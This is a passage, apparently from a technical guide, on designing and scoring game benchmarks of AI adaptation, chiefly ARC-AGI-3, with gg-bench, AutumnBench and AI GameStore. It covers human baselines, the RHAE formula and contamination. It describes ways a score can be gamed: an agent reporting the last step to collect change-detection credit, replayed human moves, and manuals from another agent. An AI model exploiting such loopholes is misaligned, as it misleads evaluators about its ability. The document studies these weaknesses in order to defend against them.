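where P is 1 for a win and 0 for a final loss. If the graph is too large to complete, treating every unexplored branch as a loss gives a lower bound on the chance of winning, and treating every one as a win gives an upper bound.

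In an invented level with four keys, the player must press three particular keys in a row, and any mistake costs a life. A player pressing keys at random has a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of winning with one life. With three lives, the chance is 1 − (63/64)³, or about 1 in 22. The Foundation's limit for a random player was one win per 10,000 tries at a level. With one life, this level would need seven correct presses in a row to meet that limit, because 4⁶ is 4,096 and 4⁷ is 16,384.

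*ARC-AGI-3* reports that a random player has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20, about 28 times the permitted rate. The Foundation accepts this for tutorial levels. Players get no instructions, so they need an early success to learn what winning looks like, and a level short enough to provide one is often short enough to win by luck. The first level also counts least toward the score.

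The exemption seems inconsistent with the 50,000-step run, which is meant to confirm that no level can be won by accident. If a try at ls20 lasted 100 steps, that run would contain 500 tries, and the chance of at least one win would be about 76%. The requirement presumably excludes tutorial levels too.

### Why a random player is too weak a check

A level can be nearly impossible to win at random and still be easy to win without understanding it. Suppose a player has to click on two particular cells out of 4,096 in the right order. Two random clicks will be right about once in 17 million tries. But if the screen contains only five coloured shapes, a program that clicks on shapes instead of individual cells has at most 25 sequences to try.

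Rudakov and colleagues built an agent on this principle that uses no training and no language model. It divides each frame into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one click target, trying the patches that look most like buttons first. It ignores the bar that counts the remaining steps, so two otherwise identical screens count as the same state. It builds its own state graph as it plays, and if the current state has no promising untried action left, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one.

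The six preview games had 52 levels. With 4,000 actions per game, a random agent solved nine levels and the search agent solved 19. In full eight-hour runs, with up to 96,000 actions per game, the search agent solved a median of 30 levels. It struggled when a level had very many states, and the method would fail in games with chance events or hidden information.

These results are for the preview, and the games released in 2026 may not have the same weakness. The results still show that a random player is a poor test of whether an agent can win without understanding, because it doesn't keep track of what it has tried. ARC-AGI-3's scoring adds a second protection by giving very little credit for a win that takes many more actions than a person needs. A builder who counts only wins lacks that protection and should run a search agent on every level before accepting it.

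Very simple policies, such as pressing one key repeatedly, are also worth testing. Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that such policies succeed in all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. This claim needs independent confirmation because some of the wins involved a software fault and the cause of at least one is unclear.

### When novelty wears off

Because even a well-made game is new only once, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that a benchmark should keep producing new games instead of relying on a fixed collection. They define a novel game as one in which the rules, object properties or goals are unknown at first, hidden or changing, so new levels of a familiar game don't count.

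Their proposal sets three requirements. Each game must have a new structure, people must find the game intuitive and learnable, and the collection must require different kinds of knowledge and ways of learning. Some games might depend on physics and others on guessing what another player wants. Some might have no instructions, while others include a demonstration. Rules can also change partway through a game, so the agent has to notice that what it learned no longer holds.

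It can be hard to make a game both new and intuitive. People often find a game intuitive because it resembles something they already know, and a language model may know the same thing from its training data. Ying and colleagues suggest making new games by changing the rules, goals or number of players in existing ones, or by combining two games. Games made this way are easier for people to pick up, but it is harder to argue that they are new to the model.

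The proposal recommends measuring adaptation by giving the agent a limited number of attempts, studying where it explores, and asking it about the rules it has inferred. It presents ARC-AGI-3 and AutumnBench, a set of small grid worlds, as examples. Its authors include Chollet and Zenna Tavares, who co-created AutumnBench, so it is not an independent endorsement of either benchmark.

### Letting a language model write the games

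A studio is a slow way to produce a constant supply of games. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, automated almost the whole process for a benchmark called gg-bench. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from 2026, separates benchmarks that vary a game's logic from those that, like Procgen, generate new levels under fixed rules. By that division, gg-bench varies the logic. It works as follows:

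1. OpenAI's o1 model writes rulebooks for 1,000 two-player games, together with the code for each game and a description of its moves. This cost $1,162.
2. Filters remove games that crash, never end or need too much computing power.
3. For each remaining game, a reinforcement-learning agent plays against itself for a million steps, and the software saves four versions of it along the way.
4. The saved versions play each other. A game stays in the benchmark only if one version beats another more than 80% of the time. The loser of the most one-sided pairing becomes the opponent for the language models under test.

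Only 126 games remained. The last step provides evidence that every opponent can be beaten, because the winning versions beat the chosen opponents 91% of the time on average. Each language model then played 30 matches of every game. Models without extended reasoning won between 7% and 10% of their matches, and the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won between 31% and 36%. All of these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

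Unlike ARC-AGI-3, gg-bench includes the full rules in the prompt, along with a list of legal moves at every turn. It tests whether a model can plan under unfamiliar rules, as an altered version of chess does, but not whether it can discover them.

The games are also less novel than they may appear. In one called Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. A player who leaves the opponent without a move wins. Mathematicians have studied this game for decades in another form, known as Dawson's chess. On a line of 13, the first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves. A model could win by recalling this strategy instead of reasoning.

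Verma and colleagues compared the programs with one another using software that detects plagiarism in code. The median game had a similarity of 0.41 to its closest match, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of that similarity comes from standard code that every game needs. Like the ARC-AGI-3 novelty test, this comparison can't detect a resemblance to games outside the benchmark.

Automatic filtering also changes the mix of games. Number games rose from 20.3% of the original 1,000 to 36.7% of those that passed, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%, probably because their winning conditions are harder to program correctly. A benchmark made this way over-represents the kinds of games the generating model can program reliably. When Verma and colleagues repeated the process with GPT-4o, a weaker model, only ten games passed, and eight of them were almost identical variants of noughts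 and crosses.

The researchers checked ten of the 126 games by hand and found that the code matched the rules in all ten. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If a quarter of the games were faulty, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. In a faulty game, a model could lose because it followed the written rules while the program applied different ones.

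The more recent *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) keeps people involved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuilt 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the computer game store Steam. A researcher played each version and asked the model for corrections, which took 4.7 rounds on average. Each game took about half an hour in total. The benchmark compared seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 106 people. Averaged across all the games, every leading model scored below 10% of the median human score.

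Those low scores are weak evidence of failure on new rules. The games deliberately copy existing ones, and people rated the similarity of their mechanics to the originals at 85.6 out of 100 on average. The prompt also includes a description of the game, and an episode lasts only two minutes, which leaves little time for learning.

Human checking will probably remain necessary for some time. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) asked coding agents to build complete games in Godot, a standard game engine, from 140 written specifications. It concluded that the task "remains far from solved". Small text games like those in gg-bench are much easier to program, but a test builder who wants richer games can't yet assume that a model's code matches its description.

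### Asking the agent what has changed

Winning a game is only indirect evidence that an agent understands its rules, since it might have stumbled on a sequence that works. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, therefore designed AutumnBench to separate learning from testing. The agent first explores a small grid world for as long as it likes, with no goal and no reward, and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tasks:

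| Task | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the correct final picture from six |
| Change detection | Plays a version in which one rule changes partway through, and reports when it changed |
| Planning | Brings part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset |

Each of the 43 worlds has all three tasks, for a total of 129 problems. In one world, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. An agent that has learned this should notice if a balloon stays where it is after someone adds a block. Change detection is particularly relevant to distribution shift because an agent that notices its old knowledge no longer applies has a chance to stop or explore again before it does something harmful.

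The scoring of this task has a flaw. An agent gets full marks for naming the step at which the change became visible or the step before it, and nothing for any earlier answer. For a later answer, let x be the reported step divided by the correct one. The score is then

1.377 / (1 − x·e⁻ˣ) − 1.178.

If the change happens at step 20, an answer of 40 scores 0.71 and an answer of 60 scores 0.44, but no late answer scores below about 0.2. An agent that noticed nothing could therefore play for a long time, report the last step and usually get some credit, as long as its actions triggered the change. A random player triggered it within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average.

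Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored higher than the models in every world and on every type of task. They also reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as if rerunning an experiment with one thing changed. The researchers suspect that this helped people learn the rules, but say they would need a different experiment to prove it.

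The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results, not the average. If only five of the twenty solved a planning problem, the human score for it would still be 100%. Each model attempted each problem only once. The models' scores also varied with the prompt's wording, although people stayed well ahead under every wording the researchers tried.

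Some of the worlds are poor tests of adaptation. Fourteen of them mirror known board or puzzle games, including Nim, so a model may recognise the rules instead of discovering them. The planning goals are also much easier to reach by luck than ARC-AGI-3's limit allows. A random player reached them within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time on average. In nine worlds it succeeded on every attempt, so success there is no evidence that an agent has learned anything.

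## Setting human baselines and computing scores

A score of 400 could be excellent in one game and worse than random play in another, so an average of raw scores mostly reflects whichever games hand out the most points. Researchers therefore put each game on a common scale, where random play scores 0 and human play scores 1. The human-normalised score is

H = (agent − random) / (human − random).

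The formula subtracts the random score because an agent can make progress without understanding anything. Rudakov and colleagues compared a random agent with one built on the language model GPT-4.1 on the three private games from the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3. The random agent completed six levels and the GPT-4.1 agent completed five.

To measure the effect of a shift, a tester can calculate the relative performance change:

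D = (H_altered − H_original) / H_original.

Here are two hypothetical agents in a game where random play scores 10 and people average 110:

| Agent | Original score | Altered score | H, original | H, altered | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 85 | 1.50 | 0.75 | −50% |
| B | 45 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −14% |

Agent A lost half its performance but still plays the altered game far better than B. Readers who saw only the last column would pick B as the robust agent, and they couldn't tell from the altered scores alone that A depended on something in the original game. A report therefore needs both the scores and the drop, as with the generalisation gap. The drop also means little when the original score is close to zero, since an agent that goes from 0.02 to 0.01 has lost 50%.

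The table uses the same human score for both versions. If the change makes the game easier for people, as most of HackAtari's simplifications did, the tester should measure the human score again on the altered version. If people average 210 there and random play still scores 10, Agent A's altered score is (85 − 10) / (210 − 10) ≈ 0.38, about half the figure in the table. The lower figure compares the agent with people who faced the same change, which is usually fairer.

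### Averaging over games

H has no upper limit, and it can become very large in a game where people barely beat random play. If random play scores 10 and people average 15, an agent that scores 110 gets H = 20, or 2,000%. One such game can dominate an average. Rudakov and colleagues cite EfficientZero, a program that reached a mean of 194.3% of human performance on Atari after two hours of play per game. It could have reached that mean without beating people in a typical game.

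The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores, then averages the rest. Suppose an agent gets these human-normalised scores in eight games:

0%, 5%, 20%, 30%, 60%, 90%, 95%, 900%

The ordinary mean is 150%, although the agent beat people in only one game. The interquartile mean leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores and gives (20 + 30 + 60 + 90) / 4 = 50%. The median is 45%, but it depends only on the two middle scores, so it tends to move more than the interquartile mean when one of them changes.

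Trimming both ends is also fairer than dropping only the worst quarter of the runs, as the lava-world experiment did, because dropping only bad runs can never lower the average. But the interquartile mean is a poor summary of robustness on its own. If the agent's two worst scores rose to 20%, the mean would stay at 50%, even though the agent had stopped failing in two games. Out-of-distribution tests are often meant to find failures in a few situations, so testers should publish the score for every game beside the average.

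### Testing people on ARC-AGI-3

In a test of adaptation, the human score in these formulas must come from players who are new to the game. During the ARC-AGI-3 preview, more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games online, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The Foundation didn't use these results for its standard scores because some people could have practised anonymously before logging in.

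For the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. (The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants, which may be the number left after exclusions.) A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game the person solved. Staff asked players to finish up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. Each person had one attempt at a game and could restart the current level but not return to a completed one. Players got the same short prompt and list of actions as the AI models.

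The Foundation planned for ten people to try each game. The 2,893 recorded attempts average about seven per candidate game, so some games must have fewer usable attempts than that. The Foundation excluded attempts of 30 actions or fewer and sessions in which people skipped quickly from game to game.

The bonus rewarded people for solving games, regardless of how many actions they took, and the time limits encouraged them to hurry. A hurried player may try a key instead of stopping to think. The human action counts are therefore probably higher than careful players would need, which makes them easier for an agent to match.

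### What "humans solve 100%" means

As with ARC-AGI-2, "humans solve 100%" describes the condition for accepting a game. Here, at least two people had to have completed every level, so the figure doesn't mean that the average person would solve all the games.

The results for the 25 public games show how large the difference is. People played them 342 times and completed every level in 145 of those plays, or 42%. The rate varied widely between games:

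| Game | Plays | Completed every level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Many of the people who failed came close. In bp35, which has nine levels, four players completed eight. But the Foundation considers the public games easier than the private ones, so the share of complete solutions is probably lower on the games it uses for official scores.

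When ARC-AGI-3 launched, a human score of 100% appeared beside scores below 1% for every AI model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that these figures are on different scales. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the AI figure also depends on how many actions the model took. The same confusion arose over ARC-AGI-2. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on that benchmark's 120 semi-private tasks.

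Selecting games by human success is reasonable, because a game that nobody can finish can't show what people do better. But if the same players are used to select a game and to measure its success rate, the measured rate will be biased upward. Suppose a game passes when at least two of ten players finish it, and 10% of people could finish a certain game. That game has about a 26% chance of passing, and whenever it passes, its recorded success rate is at least 20%, twice the true rate. A builder can avoid this bias by recruiting a second group of players to measure success rates after choosing the games.

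The selection also leaves out any game that agents can finish but people can't. Such a benchmark can show that agents lag behind people on games people can learn, but not which of the two is better at unfamiliar games in general.

### From action counts to a score

ARC-AGI-3 uses Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed, and doesn't subtract a random score. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think and use tools between them without adding to its total. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level counts as an action.

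The calculation has four steps:

1. For each completed level, divide the human count, h, by the agent's count, a. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 0.5. An unfinished level scores 0.
2. Square the result, so 0.5 becomes 0.25.
3. Take a weighted average over the game's levels, using the level number as the weight, so the early levels count least.
4. Average the game scores, giving every game equal weight.

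For a game with n levels, and leaving aside the limits on very efficient play, this gives

game score = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n), where S = (h / a)².

Here is an invented game with five levels, in which the agent fails on the last one:

| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | h / a | Squared | Weight | Weight × squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
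| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Failed | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 5.5/15 = 36.7%. Without squaring, the score would be (1 + 1 + 3 + 2)/15 = 46.7%. If it ignored efficiency and gave full credit for each completed level, it would be 10/15 = 66.7%. The unweighted completion rate is 80%, so readers need to know which of these figures a report uses.

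Because long runs are expensive, the official test stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as people do. The agent can then miss later levels too, since it has to finish each level to reach the next. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *VISTA* that one model's score on the public games rose from 47.3 to 51.7 when they relaxed the official action and time limits.

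A builder who can't afford a human study can use another reference in the same formula. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) does this for 106 maze tasks, replacing the human count with 70% of the maximum number of steps. An agent that solves a maze on the last permitted step therefore gets 0.7² = 49%. The paper describes the 70% as a practical threshold, not a human baseline, and other builders who replace the human count should also state that their reference isn't a human baseline.

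### The argument over squaring

The Foundation squares the ratio so that brute-force search earns little credit. It had reason to worry about search, because informed search won its 2025 preview competition. Developers had 30 days to build agents using three public games, and the Foundation tested eight of the entries on three private ones. These are some of the results:

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
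|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | A small network predicts which actions will change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the states it has visited and learns which moves lead to progress | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Rudakov's agent | Searches a map of states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | A language model writes code to play the game | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

StochasticGoose won by learning which actions had a visible effect and concentrating on those, which is better than pressing keys at random but doesn't require any idea of the goal. The competition ranked entries by levels completed and broke ties by number of actions. If it had ranked them by efficiency score, Fluxonian would have beaten Blind Squirrel despite completing fewer than half as many levels. The preview apparently used the ratio of human actions to agent actions without squaring it. With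 squaring, a level that takes an agent ten times as many actions as a human earns 1% instead of 10%, so most search agents would score much lower.

The drawback is that squaring can rank an agent that finishes a game below one that gets stuck. Suppose one agent completes all five levels of a game but always takes twice as many actions as people. A second agent matches people on the first three levels and fails on the fourth:

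| Agent | With squaring | Without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the game at half human efficiency | 25% | 50% |
| Matches people on three levels, then fails | 40% | 40% |

The second agent does not seem to have adapted better, since it never coped with the later levels, which combine what the earlier levels introduced.

Squaring also magnifies errors in the human baseline. If h is 20% too high, the level score is 44% too high, because 1.2² = 1.44. In *momom2's shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter momom2 argues that the baseline is very noisy and that the formula is most informative when an agent approaches human performance. The comment also compares the headline contrast between people and AI to "p-hacking", or trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. That comparison is too harsh, because the Foundation published the scoring rules and the condition behind the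 100%. But momom2 is right that the contrast shows little about average human performance.

The formula is based on Success weighted by Path Length, a measure from robot navigation that multiplies success by a ratio of path lengths without squaring it. The cutoff at five times the human count already gives some protection against brute force. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per completed level, so the cutoff would probably have stopped it on most levels. With the cutoff in place, squaring mainly separates agents that take as many actions as people from those that take two to five times as many. That difference may be worth measuring, but a report should also give the number of levels completed and the score without squaring.

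### The April 2026 change of baseline

At first, the human baseline h was the second-lowest action count any player achieved on a level. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on April 14, 2026, the Foundation replaced this with the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The Foundation had found at least one level where players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could put the lowest action count out of reach. A lucky player could then set a baseline that equally good players who guessed wrong could not match.

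Suppose five people complete a level in 18, 22, 30, 45 and 60 actions. The old baseline is 22 and the new one is 30. An agent that takes 44 actions scores (22/44)² = 25% under the old rule and (30/44)² ≈ 46% under the new one.

The median includes only people who completed the level. If their number is even, the baseline is the slower of the two middle players. With two or three finishers, the baseline is still the second-best player, as before. Five of the public games had only two or three finishers on the final level, which has the greatest weight. The new baseline is also less typical of all players than "median" suggests, because those who struggled most never reached the later levels.

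The change doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% to 0.50%, so results from before and after April aren't comparable unless they are recalculated. If the higher cap played no part, the human counts on the levels the model completed must have risen by about 41%, because √2 ≈ 1.41.

Anyone who calculates a score now should use the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* instead of copying the formula from the benchmark's paper. The formula in the paper limits the ratio before squaring it, and with a limit of 1.15 that would allow 1.15² ≈ 132%, which contradicts the stated maximum of 115%. The current rules limit the squared score itself:

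S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

Under the official scorer's formula, as Han and colleagues give it, an agent reaches the score limit by taking about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. Taking even fewer actions doesn't raise its score.

The paper's five-level formula doesn't fit the games either. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), and each game has between six and ten. The last level accounts for 33% of the score in a game with five levels, 29% with six and 18% with ten, so a program that always assumes five will compute the wrong scores.

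A final rule limits each game's score to the weighted share of levels the agent completed. If it fails on the last of five levels, it can't score more than 10/15 = 66.7%, however efficient it was before that. When an agent completes every level, though, very good play on some levels can now make up for poor play on another. Suppose it takes twice the human count on level 1 and gets the maximum on the other four. Its average is

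(1 × 0.25 + 14 × 1.15) / 15 = 109%,

which the final rule reduces to 100%. The ARC Prize Foundation still describes an AI score of 100% as matching or beating the human median on every level, but this no longer follows from the rules.

Under the final rule, we can also check how an average person would score. momom2 estimated 40% to 80% from the Foundation's graphs, with help from a language model. For five of the public games, exactly ten people played, and the Foundation lists how many levels each completed. Their weighted completion averages 67%, so their average score is at most 67%, and lower if they took more actions than the baseline. An agent could therefore score well below 100% and still beat the average person on these games.

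### How many games a test needs

A benchmark's games are a sample of the games its builders could have made, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary for this reason. For N games whose scores have standard deviation s, it is

SE = s / √N.

ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private games. If we assume an agent's game scores have a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible for a mid-range average, the standard error of its average score is 35/√55 ≈ 4.7 points. The 95% interval then extends about nine points either side of the average.

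Using the number of levels instead would make the standard error too small, because levels from the same game share most of their rules. An agent that never works out the second level also gets zero on every level after it, so one misunderstanding can produce half a dozen failures that are evidence about only one game. If these games have as many levels as the public ones, there are about 400 in total, and 35/√400 would give a standard error of less than two points.

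| Games | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 points | ±22 |
| 25 | 7.0 points | ±14 |
| 55 | 4.7 points | ±9 |
| 200 | 2.5 points | ±5 |

*Schema* uses ten public games, with 75 levels in total, to test which parts of its agent matter. If the scores varied as much as those in this table, the average would be very imprecise. Playing the same ten games again would show how much an agent's results vary from run to run, but wouldn't make the sample of games larger.

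When two agents play the same games, the tester can compare them more precisely by subtracting one agent's score from the other's in each game and calculating the standard error of the average difference. Suppose the agents average 40% and 47% over 55 games, each with a standard error of about 4.7 points. If the tester ignored the pairing, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 × √2 ≈ 6.7 points, and the seven-point gap could easily be chance. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, because both agents score low on the same games, the standard error is 15/√55 ≈ 2 points and the gap is fairly convincing.

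Very low scores need a different check because one or two levels can determine them. Completing the first level of a six-level game at human efficiency earns 1/21 of that game's score, which adds about 0.09 points to an average over 55 games. At the launch, The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by 0.12 points, which is less than two such levels would add, so the order of the three models means very little.

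## Keeping tasks secret and controlling what the agent brings to the test

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By late November, the official scores in ARC Prize's *Results* included five above 97%. Better models surely account for part of the rise, but a score also depends on how much the agent, or the people who prepared it, already knew about the test. Three kinds of preparation can raise it:

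| Preparation | How it raises the score | Possible sign | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test tasks | The agent recalls answers or winning moves | It does much worse on new tasks of equal difficulty | Keep tasks private and replace them |
| Look-alike training, which means practice on many imitations of the test | The agent recognises a kind of rule it has practised | It gains far more on this benchmark than on others that need the same skill | Make the hidden tasks unlike the published ones |
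| A harness written for the benchmark | People who know the format supply part of the strategy | It helps a lot on some games and not at all on others | Use general-purpose software and report what it does |

They need separate defences. A perfectly secret test set, for example, does nothing to stop a developer from training on imitations of it.

### Leaked tasks

A task can leak when someone publishes it, when a company stores a copy that a tester sent to its servers, or when a model with internet access enters it into a search engine. ARC Prize turns off web search during its tests to prevent the last kind of leak.

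An agent needs very little ability to score well on leaked games. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying moves people had made. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives this as one reason the official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games.

Knowledge of a task can also reach an agent without any training. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes agents that learn the public games from manuals written by another agent. On the scoreboard of Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, Grok 4.6 scored 89% with manuals from GPT-5.6, while its official score on hidden games is 2%. The two tests used different games and software, so the manuals may explain only part of the difference. But a game is no longer new to an agent that has read its manual. A builder who lets agents keep notes should therefore erase those notes before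 the test.

A builder can check for a leak by writing new tasks that are as hard for humans as the hidden ones and comparing the agent's scores on the two sets. In a game, the agent's moves also provide evidence. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the fewest actions a level needs once a player understands it from the fewest that any newcomer took. The difference is roughly the number of actions needed to find out how the level works. Suppose these figures are 12 and 30. An agent that finishes in 25 actions may simply have explored well. An agent that finishes in 12 was lucky or already knew what to do, and luck is an unlikely explanation if this happens on dozens of levels. This check works best on levels that introduce something new, because a player who has understood the earlier levels may have little left to explore.

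### How a training loop covers a test it has never seen

Look-alike training can make hidden tasks familiar although none of them has leaked. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do it:

1. A model generates new tasks in the style of the benchmark.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers and discards the wrong ones.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
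5. The improved model starts the loop again.

The third step needs no human marking because a program can check whether an answer grid exactly matches the correct one. The loop can therefore run through millions of tasks.

A simplified calculation shows how fast such a loop can cover the possible rules. Suppose every puzzle follows a chain of operations from a list of 142, the number in the program that won the 2020 competition. If there are N equally likely rules and the loop draws m tasks at random, the expected share of rules that it meets at least once is about

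1 − e^(−m/N).

| Length of the rule | Possible rules | 100,000 tasks | 1 million tasks | 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two operations | 20,164 | 99.3% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Three operations | About 2.9 million | 3.4% | 29.5% | 97.0% |
| Four operations | About 407 million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.4% |

With ten million tasks, the model would have practised about 97% of all three-step rules, and about the same share of the rules in a hidden test drawn from them. In Chollet's terms, it has far more experience, so the same score is evidence of much less efficient learning.

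Puzzle writers return to ideas such as gravity and symmetry, so real rules aren't equally likely, and a generator that imitates published puzzles would probably cover the hidden tasks faster than the table suggests. Longer rules help because the number of combinations soon outgrows the amount of practice, as the last row shows. A model that knows every operation may still solve an unfamiliar chain of four by combining them, which would be a real ability, though a narrower one than working out the operations for the first time.

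### What the colour code proves

The Foundation believes that developers' training covered the first two ARC versions in this way, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence is the passage in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta without being told the colour code.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because someone picking two different colours at random from the ten would get both right only once in 90 tries on average. The model's training data almost certainly included the code.

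But the code has been public for years, along with hundreds of tasks and the software that displays them. A model could have learned it from ordinary web pages, the public tasks, millions of look-alike tasks or leaked hidden tasks. Each of these would make the correct colours about equally likely, so the passage doesn't favour any one explanation. It also doesn't prove that Google trained for the benchmark on purpose or that familiarity raised the score.

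A tester could investigate the last question by disguising the tasks. Renumbering the colours in every grid of a task leaves most rules intact, and people should find the recoloured grids about as easy as before. If the model's score fell, part of its original score must have depended on the familiar colour numbering.

### Practice that developers admit to

Some developers say openly that they trained for the benchmark. When François Chollet announced o3's results in December 2024, he said that OpenAI had trained the system on the public training set of the first ARC version (quoted in Willison, 2024). NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, used synthetic puzzles and further training during the test. Its model had only 4 billion parameters, yet according to NVIDIA, whose researchers built it, it outperformed far larger and more expensive models on ARC-AGI-2. A specialised model can therefore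 rank above larger ones on this benchmark without being better at other unfamiliar tasks.

When a developer doesn't disclose how it trained a model, outsiders have to look for signs of targeted training, such as a much larger gain on one benchmark than on others. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, about four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the benchmark's format became public. It suggests that Anthropic may have paid people to label reasoning on similar puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and rule discovery. This is a plausible guess, but Anthropic has not explained the gain.

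The article's best evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. A model with a large general advantage in such games should have done better. However, ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for either of the other two models, so we don't know whether Opus 5 was far ahead of them on that benchmark. A firmer test would use several models with scores on both benchmarks and check whether any model improved on only one benchmark.

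### Public, semi-private and private games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. Together, the two private sets outnumber the public games by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. As with ARC-AGI-2, AI companies' servers receive only the semi-private tasks, which carries a small risk of a leak. Very few partners receive the fully private games.

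The larger change is that the private games deliberately differ from the public ones. They cover a wider range of mechanics, with limited overlap, and require players to combine more of what they have learned. A loop that imitates the 25 public demonstration games should therefore miss much of the hidden test. Imitating the public games would be good practice for the private ones if both sets came from the same distribution, as levels do in Procgen.

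Keeping tasks secret gives developers less useful feedback. ARC Prize reports that one winner of the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition found that local checks on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

The defence is also limited because private games that are new relative to the public ones may still resemble practice games that a company has invented for itself, and the Foundation can't inspect those.

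It is unclear whether the public games are easier or harder than the semi-private ones. The April 2026 paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder and that models should be expected to score higher on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which supports the paper, at least for that model.

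This matters because the Foundation's policy is to treat a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a warning that the semi-private games have been exposed. This makes sense if public scores are higher, because leaked answers would raise the semi-private score towards the public one. But if semi-private scores are higher to begin with, a leak would widen the gap. The gap also shrinks when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, whether or not anything has leaked. Fresh private tasks matched for human difficulty would provide a better warning.

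### Verified testing and data retention

Companies often publish their own ARC scores with different tasks or prompts, which makes the scores hard to compare. The Foundation therefore created ARC Prize Verified, a programme in which only its own tests on hidden tasks count as official. A panel of outside academics reviews the general approach but doesn't check every result, so readers still have to trust the Foundation for individual scores. Five AI labs helped fund ARC-AGI-3, and the Foundation says donors get no influence over testing and no special access to hidden tasks.

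ARC Prize limits testing to trusted providers and normally requires a commercial service to earn more than $10 million a month. Its reasoning is that a company with many customers is under pressure to build models that work on more than a benchmark. This is a weak safeguard because a company can improve its product and train for a famous test at the same time. A zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps none of the data from the test, is a more direct protection.

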